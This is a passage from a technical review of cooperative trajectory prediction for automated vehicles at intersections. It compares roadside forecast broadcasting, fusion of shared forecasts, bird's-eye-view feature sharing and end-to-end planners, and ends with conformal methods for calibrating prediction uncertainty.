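Co-MTP still needs a vehicle whose network has been trained to use this particular mix of roadside data. *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* removes that requirement. Its model, I2XTraj, runs at the roadside and broadcasts forecasts to any vehicle that subscribes. The vehicle sends nothing back, and it can pass the forecasts to its planner or use them to guide its own predictor.

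A roadside unit can't identify which cars are autonomous or which road users matter to each of them, so I2XTraj forecasts the motion of every road user at the junction, sometimes more than a hundred. It produces six joint forecasts, each with one trajectory per road user. In one forecast, a left-turning car might wait for an oncoming car, and in another it might go first. Forecasting the two cars separately could put both in the same space at the same time.

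The model works in three steps:

1. It encodes past movements, lanes and traffic lights, including the time until each light changes.
2. It estimates how likely each road user is to make each of several manoeuvres.
3. It proposes a trajectory for each manoeuvre, then adjusts the proposals with attention across road users, time steps and the six scenes.

The manoeuvres correspond to distance ranges based on the size of the junction. For a junction 40 m across, the six ranges are under 1 m (stopping), 1–10 m, 10–20 m, 20–30 m, 30–40 m and over 40 m. This keeps the forecasts from all being slight variations of the same manoeuvre. Training also penalizes forecasts that leave the road.

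For traffic lights, the model computes

$$s=\sin\left(\frac{t_{\text{remain}}}{T\,(1/3)^d}\right),$$

where $t_{\text{remain}}$ is the time left, $T$ is the longest signal cycle, and $d$ is 0 for red, 1 for green and 2 for yellow. As printed, the formula can give two colours the same value. With a 120 s cycle, a red light with 30 s left and a green light with 10 s left both give about 0.25. The value for green changes three times as fast, so the network could distinguish them by comparing successive frames.

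Traffic-signal data can reveal intentions that motion alone does not. In one example, a car creeps forward in a lane for left turns and U-turns while the left-turn light is red. I2XTraj correctly forecasts a U-turn.

On V2X-Seq's roadside-only recordings, I2XTraj had a minFDE of 1.49 m and a miss rate of 0.23, compared with 2.83 m and 0.47 for HiVT. When the team scored whole scenes instead of single targets, I2XTraj's end-point error was 1.12 m, compared with 1.62 m for HPNet, a strong predictor from work on junctions without signals. The team also tested I2XTraj and HPNet on SinD, a set of drone recordings from one junction in Tianjin. For forecasts of 1.8 s, I2XTraj's end-point error was 0.21 m and HPNet's was 0.25 m.

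The traffic-light data, manoeuvre step and map contributed less to I2XTraj's accuracy than the paper's title suggests. Removing the traffic-light data alone raised the whole-scene error on V2X-Seq from 1.12 to 1.21 m. The error rose to 1.16 m without the manoeuvre step and to 1.14 m without the map. All three reduced versions were still far more accurate than HPNet, so most of I2XTraj's advantage seems to come from the rest of the network or its training.

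The team also used tracks merged by PP-VIC as input to I2XTraj, which lowered its minFDE to 1.27 m (Kong and colleagues list 1.34 m). The paper reports this as better than Co-MTP's 1.33 m, but 1.33 m matches the result for the Co-MTP version without future inputs. The complete Co-MTP reached 1.15 m using a plan taken from the recorded future.

This merged-track test doesn't involve sending forecasts. The case for the broadcast scheme rests on the roadside-only results, which show that a roadside unit can forecast the road users it has tracked. The study leaves how vehicles should use those forecasts for future work, so it doesn't measure how much a vehicle with a blocked view would gain from them, or how much accuracy would be lost when the vehicle places them on its own map.

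### Fusing forecasts from independent observers

A vehicle that receives forecasts still has to combine them with its own. Abdel Madjid and colleagues developed a way to do this without joint training. They tested it only with forecasts shared between vehicles, so the results apply to roadside sharing only by analogy.

Each vehicle broadcasts one predicted trajectory per road user in map coordinates, with a GPS timestamp and a variance for every point. The receiver discards points whose timestamps have passed, then compares the first remaining point with the positions of the road users it is tracking. If the forecast matches one of them, the receiver adds it to a pool of forecasts for that road user. If it matches none and seems relevant, the receiver adds a new road user known only from shared data.

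For a road user that the vehicle tracks itself, a gate lets the vehicle use the pool only when the Kalman filter has gone several frames without a detection or its uncertainty has risen well above the usual level for that track. Otherwise the vehicle keeps its own forecast unchanged.

When the gate is open, the software uses Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth curve to noisy points. It calculates the differences $r_s$ between the shared forecasts and the vehicle's own at times $T_s$, then estimates a correction for the times $T$ that the vehicle needs:

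$$\hat r(T)=K(T,T_s)\,\big[K(T_s,T_s)+\Sigma_s\big]^{-1} r_s .$$

The matrix $K$ describes how similar the corrections at two times should be, and $\Sigma_s$ contains the senders' variances. Suppose a shared forecast has one point, 1 m ahead of the vehicle's own, and $K=1$ m². The correction is $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$ m if the sender's variance is 0.25 m², but 0.2 m if the variance is 4 m². As in inverse-variance merging, less certain data gets less weight, but here the vehicle's own uncertainty affects only the gate. For road users known only from shared data, the software fits the curve directly to the shared forecasts.

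Forecasts can differ in length and frame rate, because the curve gives a value for any time. On V2V4Real, which contains real recordings from two cars, the team ran the complete sequence of detection, tracking and 2 s prediction. These are the results on the test recordings, without and with sharing:

| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Road users predicted within 0.5 m | 24.88% → 26.57% | 37.78% → 39.00% |
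| Road users with no matching forecast | 54.44% → 52.77% | 45.11% → 43.36% |
| Average end-point error (m) | 3.05 → 3.03 | 2.72 → 2.76 |

The share predicted within 0.5 m rose by 1.69 and 1.22 percentage points. The paper writes these gains as percentages, but the relative increases are 6.8% and 3.2%. On the validation recordings, vehicle 1 gained 1.21 points and vehicle 2 gained 1.69, so neither car consistently benefited more.

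The average end-point error covers only road users with a matching forecast. It can rise when sharing adds road users who are hard to predict, even though a rough forecast for them is better than none. In the paper, "miss rate" means the fraction of road users without a matching forecast, which differs from the usual definition.

Almost all of the benefit came from these added road users. For road users the vehicle was already tracking, fusion reduced the end-point error on DeepAccident by only 0.02 to 0.06 m, from roughly 2.8 m.

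Sharing forecasts also recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to occlusion. In OPV2V, another simulated dataset, the team removed detections of road users who were more than 75% hidden. On the validation scenes, the percentage of road users that vehicle 1 predicted to within 0.5 m fell from 55.2% to 36.5%. Sharing raised it to 38.2%, recovering about a tenth of the loss. The gain on these scenes grew from 0.5 percentage points with one sender to 2.6 with six, but on the test scenes it levelled off at 0.4 points after the second sender.

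The OPV2V tests partly support the claim that the method suits mixed equipment. The gain was almost the same whether the receiver and senders used different types of predictor or the same type. Mismatched forecast lengths were more of a problem. In one test, a receiver forecasting 3 s ahead had an end-point error of 3.63 m on its own. Adding shared 3 s forecasts barely changed the error (3.65 m), but adding 2 s forecasts raised it to 3.85 m, probably because the software had to guess the correction for the last second.

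Average prediction time roughly quadrupled, from 13–15 ms to 44–70 ms, which still fits within the 100 ms between frames. Most of the extra time went into refitting the curve's settings at every step.

A roadside unit could also be the sender in this method. Its high viewpoint and surveyed position might let it fill more gaps than another car can, but the 1.69 points are not an estimate of that benefit.

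### Evidence the receiver can't re-examine

Wan and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of sending detections, tracks and forecasts, using the same detector, tracker and predictor each time. Shared tracks raised their combined score for detection and forecasting to 12.2, compared with 10.3 for shared detections and 9.7 for shared forecasts. Sending forecasts also took about ten times as much data as sending tracks.

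The team attributes this result to tracking errors, which averaging forecasts can't repair. If the roadside tracker assigns a cyclist's track number to a passing car, the forecast starts from a mixture of two histories. A vehicle that receives the track could detect the jump and split the track there, but the forecast alone shows only a smooth, plausible path. The same forecast-sharing method scored 10.2 without pose correction, so the ranking of forecasts and detections could easily be due to chance. Better tracks might also make shared forecasts more competitive.

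Averaging can also produce a path that matches neither forecast. If the roadside unit forecasts that a car will turn left and the vehicle's own predictor has it going straight, the average runs between the two, perhaps across a traffic island. A single trajectory with a variance can't express "either left or straight". *CMP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier vehicle-to-vehicle system, shares several trajectories with probabilities and combines them with attention. Its average error was 16.4% lower than without cooperation, but the vehicles also shared sensor features, so only part of that gain can come from the forecasts. *UniMM-V2X* (2025) sends the internal summaries that its network turns into forecasts. These can preserve more detail, but the receiver needs a compatible network.

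### Counting the same error twice

Abdel Madjid and colleagues let vehicles broadcast only their own unfused forecasts, so a vehicle can't receive its own data back and count it as independent evidence. This rule doesn't remove errors that observers share. Suppose four observers each forecast a cyclist's position with a standard deviation of 1 m. If their errors are independent, the average forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8 because they use similar predictors and the same map, the standard deviation of the average is 0.92 m.

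The points within one forecast share errors too. If the sender overestimates a car's speed, every point is too far ahead, but the fusion formula treats their errors as independent. In the earlier example, with a variance of 4 m², one point moved the forecast by 0.2 m. If the sender provides 20 such points, all 1 m ahead, and the curve assumes a constant correction, they move it by $1/(1+4/20)\approx0.83$ m, because the receiver gives the sender's one speed estimate nearly the weight of 20 separate ones.

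In Co-MTP, the same roadside track can enter the network as part of the merged track, as its own node and through the roadside forecast. The network can learn during training to allow for this repetition under normal conditions, but a new error in the track would still affect all three inputs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the full system's loss of accuracy when they add position noise to this kind of compounding error.

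### When the ego vehicle changes what happens

A roadside forecast must assume something about what the ego vehicle will do. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left, and the roadside system forecasts that an oncoming car will continue at 10 m/s because the ego vehicle will probably keep waiting. If the ego vehicle edges forward instead, the oncoming driver may slow down. The opposite error is more dangerous. The roadside system may forecast that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb because a car is approaching, but the car may then slow down, which encourages the pedestrian to cross.

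I2XTraj's one-way broadcast can't account for the ego vehicle's plan, because the vehicle never sends it. The six joint scenes partly solve this, since each includes a trajectory for the ego vehicle. The vehicle could select the scenes in which that trajectory resembles its plan and use the other road users' predicted movements from those.

In recorded traffic, drivers often turn because they have already seen the oncoming car braking. A predictor trained on those recordings learns that turning and braking occur together, but not which causes which. If it predicts a scene in which the ego vehicle goes first and the oncoming car slows down, that doesn't mean going first will make the car slow down. Co-MTP has the same problem, since its training plans come from the paths that drivers took after seeing how others behaved. Open-loop tests can't expose this error, because the oncoming car follows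 its recorded path whatever the ego vehicle does.

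## Sending sensor features for joint perception and prediction

A roadside unit must detect a road user before it can send a track or forecast for them. If only a cyclist's helmet shows above a parked van, the detector may report nothing. The unit can instead send features from an earlier stage of its neural network, before detection. The vehicle combines these with its own features, and a single model uses the combined features to detect road users and predict their movements.

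*V2VNet* (2020) was an early example of feature sharing between vehicles. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes feature sharing as the mainstream compromise between sending raw data, which takes a lot of bandwidth, and sending detected objects, which leaves information out.

### From two grids to one set of predictions

Most of these systems use bird's-eye-view features. The network divides the ground around a sensor into a grid of $H\times W$ cells and computes a list of $C$ numbers for each cell. Training determines what those numbers represent, and people usually can't interpret them individually.

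The vehicle has to lay the roadside grid over its own, which engineers call warping. With the sensor positions $t$ and headings $\theta$ used earlier, the software finds the point in the roadside grid that corresponds to each cell $x$ in the vehicle's grid:

$$\tilde F_r(x)=F_r\big(q(x)\big),\qquad q(x)=R(\theta_r)^{\top}\big(R(\theta_v)\,x+t_v-t_r\big).$$

In the earlier example, the cell 25 m ahead of the car and 2 m to its left corresponds to a point 15 m ahead of the roadside sensor and 3 m to its left. The vehicle takes the roadside features from that point. Such points rarely fall on the centre of a cell, so the software blends the features of the four nearest cells. If each cell is half a metre wide, the 1.05 m shift from the earlier heading error would still misplace the roadside features by about two cells.

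Attention then combines the observers, typically cell by cell. In the version used by V2XPnP, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, the fused features for observer $i$ are

$$F_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}V_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\big(Q_i W_{ij} K_j\big),$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned summaries of each observer's features. The matrix $W_{ij}$ depends on whether each observer is a vehicle or a roadside unit, so the network can learn to treat a high, fixed sensor differently from another car. Attention can combine successive frames in a similar way.

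The last layers turn the fused grid into predictions. Some systems output a box for each road user and a displacement $\delta_k$ for each future step, so a road user starting at $p_0$ has the predicted position $p_0+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\delta_k$ after $n$ steps. Others output occupancy, the probability that each cell will contain something at each future moment. Occupancy needs no track and can represent an unfamiliar kind of object, but it doesn't identify which object occupies a cell.

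### Evidence too weak for either detector

Suppose cyclists are present in 5% of places like the one behind the van. The vehicle's partial view raises the probability to 30%, and the roadside sensor's view, taken alone, also gives 30%. If both detectors report only objects above 50%, both lists are empty and merging them adds nothing. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, however, together they give odds of

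$$\frac{(0.3/0.7)^2}{0.05/0.95}\approx 3.5,$$

or a probability of 78%. A network that receives both sets of features doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it can learn to do something similar.

The 78% figure assumes that the two observations are independent. It would be far too high for a bicycle chained to a railing, which can look like a cyclist from both sides. A roadside unit could also preserve weak evidence without sharing features, by sending its uncertain detections with their scores, but the vehicle would then have to deal with more false detections. None of the studies below counts the road users that both detectors missed and the fused features revealed, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

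### What each level of sharing costs

In V2X-Seq's tracking benchmark, Yu and colleagues compared three levels of sharing with lidar data and no added delay. The accuracy score, MOTA, starts at 100% and falls with each missed object, false detection and identity switch.

| What the roadside sends | Data per second | Tracking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 39.3% |
| Detected objects | 3.3 kB | 53.2% |
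| Network features | 620 kB | 54.8% |
| Raw lidar points | 13 MB | 56.0% |

Sending detected objects gave 83% of the improvement from sending raw data, with about 1/4,000 as much data. Sending features instead of objects took roughly 190 times as much data and added 1.6 percentage points. The benchmark covers only cars, vans, buses and trucks, so features might help more with pedestrians and cyclists, who are more easily hidden from view. It also measures tracking rather than prediction, and later tests show that delay changes the ranking.

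Features are smaller than raw data only after compression. A grid of 200 × 200 cells with 256 numbers per cell, at 4 bytes each, takes 41 MB, so sending it twice a second would take 82 MB/s, about six times the rate for raw lidar points in the table. Raw points can also be compressed. Wan and colleagues used a neural network to compress them by a factor of up to 34 and fed the result to a model that detects and forecasts jointly. At that ratio, V2X-Seq's 13 MB/s would fall to about 0.4 MB/s, less than the rate the features needed. They report that sharing improved forecasting overall but made end-point errors and miss rates somewhat worse, and they suggest the compression may be the cause.

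### V2XPnP: two seconds of history in one message

*V2XPnP* (Zhou, Xiang et al., 2024) studies when to send features as well as what to send. If a roadside unit sends only its current frame, a newly arrived vehicle has to wait for a history to build up. At 10 m/s, a vehicle waiting for 2 s of history would travel 20 m of V2XPnP's 50 m communication range. In V2XPnP, each observer instead combines its own last 2 s of lidar features and sends the result as a single grid.

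After 32-fold compression, a message is 0.269 megabits (about 34 kB), which Zhou and colleagues estimate would take 10–20 ms to send. The message is still more than 20 times the 1,500-byte limit that Abdel Madjid and colleagues adopted for forecasts. Zhou and colleagues compare it with sending five messages of the same size, one for each past frame. Sending one message instead of five saves data mainly at first contact, because a vehicle that stores earlier messages needs only one new message per frame either way.

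Combining the frames before sending also reduced the average end-point error after 3 s from 2.84 to 2.36 m, probably because each observer processes its own history before compression removes detail. V2XPnP makes one forecast per road user, so these errors aren't comparable with the best-of-six results on V2X-Seq.

Inside each observer, temporal attention compares the same grid cell across frames. A car travelling at 10 m/s moves 5 m between frames half a second apart, so it will have left the cell. The network therefore alternates temporal attention with attention over small, medium and large areas of the grid, which can connect the car's successive positions.

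V2XPnP moves the lidar points into the ego vehicle's coordinates before computing features, which avoids warping the grid afterwards. But a roadside unit serving ten vehicles would then have to compute ten sets of features for every frame.

#### The dataset

The team also built the V2XPnP Sequential Dataset from real traffic, using two vehicles and two roadside units with lidars and cameras. It contains maps covering 24 intersections and 100 scenes, each 10 to 28 s long, with an average of 136 tracked objects per scene. Annotators drew the bounding boxes by hand, whereas software generated V2X-Seq's forecasting tracks.

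Software then linked boxes that overlapped across views or continued from one frame to the next, and gave every connected group one identity. This can reconnect a track that an occlusion has broken in one view. One false link could also give two road users the same identity for the whole scene, although the team reviewed each object eight times.

The dataset also let the team measure how much imperfect detection harms forecasts. An ordinary predictor had an end-point error of 1.26 m when given perfect histories and 3.24 m when given histories from the vehicle's own detections. Adding detections from other observers reduced the error only to 2.81 m. Detection errors therefore seem to affect accuracy more than any difference between good predictors does, which is the main argument for training detection and prediction together.

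#### Results by type of cooperation

The main score, EPA, covers both tasks. It counts the road users that the system detects and forecasts to within 2 m, subtracts half a point for each false detection, and divides by the true number of road users. With 100 road users, 60 good forecasts and 20 false detections, EPA is 50%. All the tests are open-loop.

| Who cooperates | No sharing | Detected objects | Raw lidar | V2XPnP features |
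|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle with another vehicle and up to two roadside units | 31.6% | 33.0% | 36.7% | 48.2% |
| Roadside unit with another unit and up to two vehicles | 31.7% | 32.9% | 39.5% | 46.0% |
| Two vehicles | 27.5% | 30.5% | 26.9% | 40.6% |
| Two roadside units | 31.7% | 41.6% | 37.7% | 42.8% |

Sharing features scored highest in every row, but between two roadside units it beat sharing object lists by only 1.2 points. Raw data should contain everything that features do, so its lower scores must come from the networks used to process it. When the team gave both approaches V2XPnP's temporal attention and tested detection alone, the gap for the ego vehicle shrank to three points (74% against 71%).

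The "no sharing" system also lacks some of V2XPnP's improvements, so the 16.6-point difference in the first row overstates the value of cooperation. The paper's ablation study gives a fairer estimate. EPA was 33.8% with V2XPnP's temporal attention but no sharing, 44.4% with sharing added, and 48.2% with the map added too.

Sharing features mainly helped V2XPnP detect more road users. Its detection score rose from 57.2% to 71.3%, while its end-point error fell only from 2.76 to 2.70 m. As with shared forecasts, the newly detected road users may be harder to predict, which could hide an improvement for the others. Adding the map lowered the error to 2.36 m. When two vehicles shared features, the error was 3.28 m, slightly worse than the 3.12 m of the system without sharing.

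The dataset does not isolate how much a roadside unit helps a vehicle. In the first row of the table, the ego vehicle may also receive data from another vehicle, and 42 of the 100 scenes have no roadside unit. The gain over no sharing was 3.5 points larger in that row than for two vehicles alone, but the scenes differ, and there are only 14 test scenes in all. As Wan and colleagues note, V2XPnP also has no published results on V2X-Seq.

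Training a model to detect and predict together is difficult. Zhou and colleagues first trained V2XPnP to detect from single frames, then to predict, then to do both, and only then added other observers. It still detected slightly less well than a version trained only for detection. Their version of V2VNet scored 25.3% with shared features, while the system without sharing scored 31.6%. They attribute V2VNet's lower score partly to its lack of a map. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a follow-up to V2XPnP that limits conflicts between the two tasks during training without a manual schedule.

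### From shared features to a planned path

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving through V2X Cooperation* (Yu, Yang et al., 2024) had already extended joint training to planning. Its system, UniV2X, sends a query, which is a list of 256 numbers, for each detected object or lane. It also sends two grids that give the current occupancy probability $P_0$ and its rate of change $P_1$, from which the vehicle estimates occupancy after time $t$ as $P_0+tP_1$. Sending the queries and these two grids instead of a full feature grid takes 0.81 MB/s, compared with 82 MB/s for the uncompressed features.

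UniV2X discards some of the weak evidence that is a reason to send features. It filters out low-scoring queries before sending them, and where the two occupancy grids overlap, it keeps the higher probability. If both grids give a 30% probability for the hidden cyclist, the combined probability is therefore still 30%. The roadside sensor also detects the ego vehicle, so UniV2X has to delete anything inside the vehicle's outline. If the relative pose is wrong, part of that detection can remain and appear as an obstacle in front of the car.

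In open-loop tests on DAIR-V2X, the recordings used for V2X-Seq's tracking data, roadside data reduced the average collision rate of the planned path from 0.89% to 0.34%. The rates are all close to multiples of 0.148%, which suggests about 675 test samples. If so, the number of planned paths with a collision at 4.5 s fell from about ten to four. Roadside data did not bring the planned path closer to the human driver's, with an average error of 3.48 m compared with 3.44 m without it.

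*V2X-WAM* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the message further and uses it to predict how traffic will develop if the vehicle follows a particular plan. The network proposes a path, predicts occupancy and movement around it for the next few seconds, and adjusts the path accordingly. The message is a 64 × 64 grid with 12 one-byte numbers per cell. It is 49,200 bytes including scaling factors, so sending two messages a second takes 98 kB/s.

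That grid is coarse. If it covers the system's full 100 × 150 m area, each cell is about 1.6 × 2.3 m, much larger than a pedestrian. Rounding each value to one byte can also erase weak evidence. The largest value in each of the 12 layers sets that layer's step size, so a largest value of 12.7 gives a step of 0.1, and anything below 0.05 becomes zero.

V2X-WAM multiplies the roadside features by a reliability weight. One part of the weight falls as the time difference between the vehicle and roadside sensors grows, and the network learns the other part for each cell by comparing the vehicle's features with the roadside ones. Without this weighting, the average path error was 1.22 m, worse than the 1.11 m of a version trained with no roadside data. With it, the error fell to 0.97 m. When a truck blocks its view, though, the vehicle has little data of its own to check the roadside features against.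 *Defer to Plan* (2026) lets the planner set the weighting according to the driving situation, and reports results from the V2Xverse simulator.

You et al. tested V2X-WAM on the tracking part of V2X-Seq, again open-loop, and report an error 35% lower than UniMM-V2X's 1.49 m. Without roadside data, V2X-WAM's error was already 0.38 m lower than UniMM-V2X's, so roadside data accounts for 0.14 m of the 0.52 m difference. V2X-WAM also builds its paths around the car's current velocity. The UniV2X team removed that input from every system they compared because it strongly affects open-loop scores.

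To isolate the roadside message's effect on prediction, You and colleagues kept the planned path fixed and muted the message only where it enters the prediction stage. In two example scenes, they plotted predicted occupancy along a 6 m wide strip of road for the next 3 s. Without the message, the predictions became faint or spread out in several areas that traffic would occupy. Restoring it made those predictions stronger and closer to the true positions.

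The test supports the idea that the message carries information about future traffic, but it produced no numerical score. The message was also missing from only 3% of training examples, so the network may have performed poorly because the input was unfamiliar. The version retrained without roadside data is a fairer comparison. Its predicted occupied areas overlapped the true ones by 19.8%, compared with 23.1% for the full system.

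### OmniV2X: standard messages instead of features

*OmniV2X* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) goes back to sending detected objects, but a large network determines how they are used. The roadside system sends each object's position, size, heading, velocity and type in an existing standard format. The vehicle turns these into tokens (lists of numbers the network can process) and adds them to tokens from its front camera. A generative planner starts with random movements and refines them step by step into a path, using attention to draw on both sources. It outputs only the ego vehicle's path, so any prediction of other road users' movements is implicit.

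The stated data rate of 1,408 bytes per second is calculated from 16 objects at 44 bytes each, sent twice a second. The messages actually processed were in a less compact format and averaged 4,231 bytes per second. The limit of 16 objects could matter more than the rate, since V2X-Seq's forecasting scenes have about 50 roadside tracks each. The 16 objects chosen should include any hidden pedestrian.

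In open-loop tests on V2X-Seq, OmniV2X had an average path error of 0.86 m and a collision rate of 0.06%. Most of its advantage came from pretraining on a large set of single-vehicle recordings. Without pretraining, the error was 1.56 m, slightly worse than UniMM-V2X's. Roadside messages reduced the error by only 5.6%, or 11.9% on a harder subset.

| System | Roadside sends | Data per second | Path error without → with roadside data (m) |
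|---|---|---|---|
| UniV2X | Queries and occupancy grids | 810 kB | 3.44 → 3.48 |
| V2X-WAM | Compressed features | 98 kB | 1.11 → 0.97 |
| OmniV2X | Standard object messages | 1.4 kB | about 0.91 → 0.86 |

UniV2X's errors are averages over 2.5 to 4.5 s and the others' over 1 to 3 s, so only the changes within each row are informative, and these are small in all three. Path error is a crude measure of the benefit under occlusion, because the human driver whose path serves as the reference had no roadside data. If the driver didn't slow down for a hidden pedestrian, a planner that does slow down gets a worse score.

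OmniV2X's results weaken the argument that a planner needs features, but don't settle it, because nobody has trained the same planner with both features and detections. *CooperDrive* (2026) also shares detections instead of features, and took an average of 89 ms from sensing to planning in a real-world test.

### Compatible networks and checkable messages

Feature sharing works only if the vehicle's network can interpret the numbers that the roadside network sends. Two networks with the same design will generally use these numbers differently if they are trained separately. For example, the 17th number in a cell might respond to pedestrians in one network and to kerbs in the other. Peng and colleagues cite these model-specific features as an obstacle to standardization. Wan and colleagues note that feature-sharing systems often need joint training, and sometimes retraining for each new task.

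Ten vehicle manufacturers and five roadside suppliers could create 50 combinations to train and test, and an update on either side could mean retesting some of them. A standard object message needs only 15 implementations, one for each company. The V2XPnP comparisons don't test this problem, because Zhou and colleagues gave every observer the same kind of lidar network.

Feature messages are also harder to audit than object lists. If a vehicle brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, an investigator can find the pedestrian in the roadside unit's object list and compare the entry with the camera footage. A stored feature message is a grid of unlabelled numbers that can be interpreted only with the exact version of the network that used it. The UniV2X paper makes a similar argument for sending occupancy grids, which people can read directly and a vehicle can check for corrupted data.

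Wan and colleagues propose sending compressed features from which the vehicle reconstructs lidar points. Any detector could then use the points, and an engineer could inspect them. However, the vehicle and the roadside unit would still need the same compression network, and a reconstruction can contain points that no sensor measured. An engineer could also run the detection stage on the roadside's features alone and compare the result with the vehicle's own detections. The vehicle cannot detect a pedestrian hidden behind a truck, so in that case the check would show what the network detected from the roadside's features but not whether anyone was there.

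## How reliable the stated uncertainty of fused forecasts is

Suppose the ego vehicle is about to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. A fused forecast puts the oncoming car 8 m short of the crossing point when the ego vehicle clears it. The ego vehicle can go if such forecasts are almost always right to within 4 m, but should wait if they are often 15 m out. The planner therefore needs a region around each forecast that contains the true path with a known probability. A region that is too small risks a collision, and one that is too large can leave the planner with no path it can treat as safe. Coverage is the share of cases in which the region contains the true path.

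Prediction networks produce outputs that resemble such a region. V2INet gives a position and a spread for each future step, and a probability for each of its six trajectories. Training adjusts the spreads to make the recorded positions as likely as possible, assuming that errors follow a Laplace distribution (a curve with a sharp peak) and are independent along the two axes. Real errors may not follow that curve, and a network can be overconfident about scenes it hasn't trained on. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) calls outputs of this kind heuristic. The probabilities are no more reliable, since Chen and colleagues show scenes in which V2INet's most probable trajectory is not the closest to what the car did.

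### Calibrating with past errors

Conformal prediction sets the size of the region from errors the predictor has actually made. It works on top of any trained predictor. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. Run the predictor on $n$ calibration cases that it did not train on, and give each an error score $s_i$, such as the distance between the forecast and true end points.
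2. Choose an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$ and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score as the threshold $\hat q$.
3. For a new road user, draw the region that contains every position with a score of at most $\hat q$.

Suppose the end-point errors in nine calibration cases are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.0 m. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the eighth smallest error, because $(9+1)\times0.8=8$. The region is therefore a circle of radius 2.6 m around the forecast end point. For 90% coverage, the radius is 4.0 m. For 95%, nine cases are too few, so the region is infinite.

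The method assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the nine old cases and the new one is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, and in eight of them it is no larger than 2.6 m. In general,

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{truth in region})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. This holds however bad the predictor is, but a bad predictor gets huge regions. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, calibrated a predictor that assumes constant speed and heading on nuScenes. A 90% region for a car's position 6 s ahead had a radius of 24 m.

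The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. Long and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of 1,000 cases each, and only 55% gave coverage of at least 90%. The shortfalls are small, since a set of that size typically gives between 88% and 92%. A radius of 26.8 m instead of 24 m was enough for every set to reach the target.

### Covering all 50 steps

A planner that checks a whole manoeuvre needs the road user to stay inside the predicted region at every step of the forecast, and a V2X-Seq forecast has 50 steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) calibrates the uncertainty of predicted positions, and coverage on highway data came close to the 95% target, but covering individual positions is a weaker property than covering the whole path. If each of 50 steps had 90% coverage and the errors were independent, only $0.9^{50}\approx0.5\%$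 of paths would stay inside the region throughout.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed failure rate equally among the prediction steps. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 50 steps, each step may fail in 0.2% of cases, which keeps the chance of a failure at any step to at most 10%, however the errors at different steps are related. Each step's threshold then depends on the largest 0.2% of calibration errors, so with fewer than about 500 calibration cases the prediction region is infinite.

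The Bonferroni correction makes prediction regions larger than necessary because errors at different time steps tend to occur together. A forecast that is badly wrong after 4 s is usually still wrong after 5 s. Suppose ten of 100 calibration paths exceed the threshold at 4 s and ten exceed the threshold at 5 s. If eight paths exceed both, only 12 leave the region at one or both times, and slightly larger thresholds would reduce that to ten. Bonferroni allows only five failures at each time, to keep the total at ten even if no path fails twice.

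A copula is a function that describes how the errors at different steps go together. Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, divide the calibration cases into two parts. The first part converts an error at step $j$ into a rank $u_j$ between 0 and 1. With the $n_2$ cases in the second part, the software looks for the lowest set of rank limits $u_j^*$ that satisfies

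$$\frac{\text{number of paths with } u_j<u_j^* \text{ at every step}}{n_2+1}\ge1-\alpha,$$

and converts the limits back to metres. On 3 s forecasts from the first Argoverse dataset, with a 90% target, Bonferroni regions covered 98.8% of paths and had an average area of 397. The copula regions covered 90.2% with an area of 127. The price is a need for more calibration data. In another test with only 100 cases, one of three runs fell short of the target.

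### V2INet's regions on V2X-Seq

Chen and colleagues applied both methods to V2INet. They used four fifths of V2X-Seq's validation scenes for calibration and the rest for testing, and compared three error scores. The L1 score treats the errors along the two axes separately, the L2 score is the straight-line distance, and the Z-score divides the error by the network's own stated spread. The study gives no unit for area, but its positions are in metres, so the areas should be in square metres. These are the results for a 90% target:

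| Regions | Whole path inside | Average area (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own | 31% | 215 |
| Bonferroni, L1 | 99% | 1,139 |
| Bonferroni, L2 | 99% | 3,672 |
| Bonferroni, Z-score | 99% | 25,098 |
| Copula, L1 | 88% | 43 |
| Copula, L2 | 93% | 65 |
| Copula, Z-score | 86% | 7,635 |

The network's own regions covered only 78% of individual steps, which is poor even by this easier standard. Yet they were on average five times as large as the copula regions with the L1 score. The network probably overstated its uncertainty greatly for some road users and understated it greatly for others. The Z-score results are consistent with this, because the network's spreads had to be enlarged enormously to cover the cases it got wrong.

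An area of 43 m² equals a circle of radius 3.7 m, which a planner could use. The smallest Bonferroni regions equal a circle of radius 19 m, which is too large for many junctions. The L1 regions fell slightly short of their target coverage, reaching 76% when the target was 80%. Chance may explain some of this shortfall, particularly because road users in the same scene affect one another, so there are fewer independent cases than there are road users.

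The 43 m² is also smaller than the area a planner would have to avoid. Calibration used only the forecast trajectory closest to the truth, and a path counted as covered if it stayed inside the region around any one of the six forecasts. While driving, there is no way to tell which forecast will be closest, so the planner has to keep clear of all six regions, up to 257 m² if they don't overlap. If V2INet forecasts that a car will probably go straight but may turn left, for example, the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the region around the straight path alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using only the best trajectory discards information about the others.

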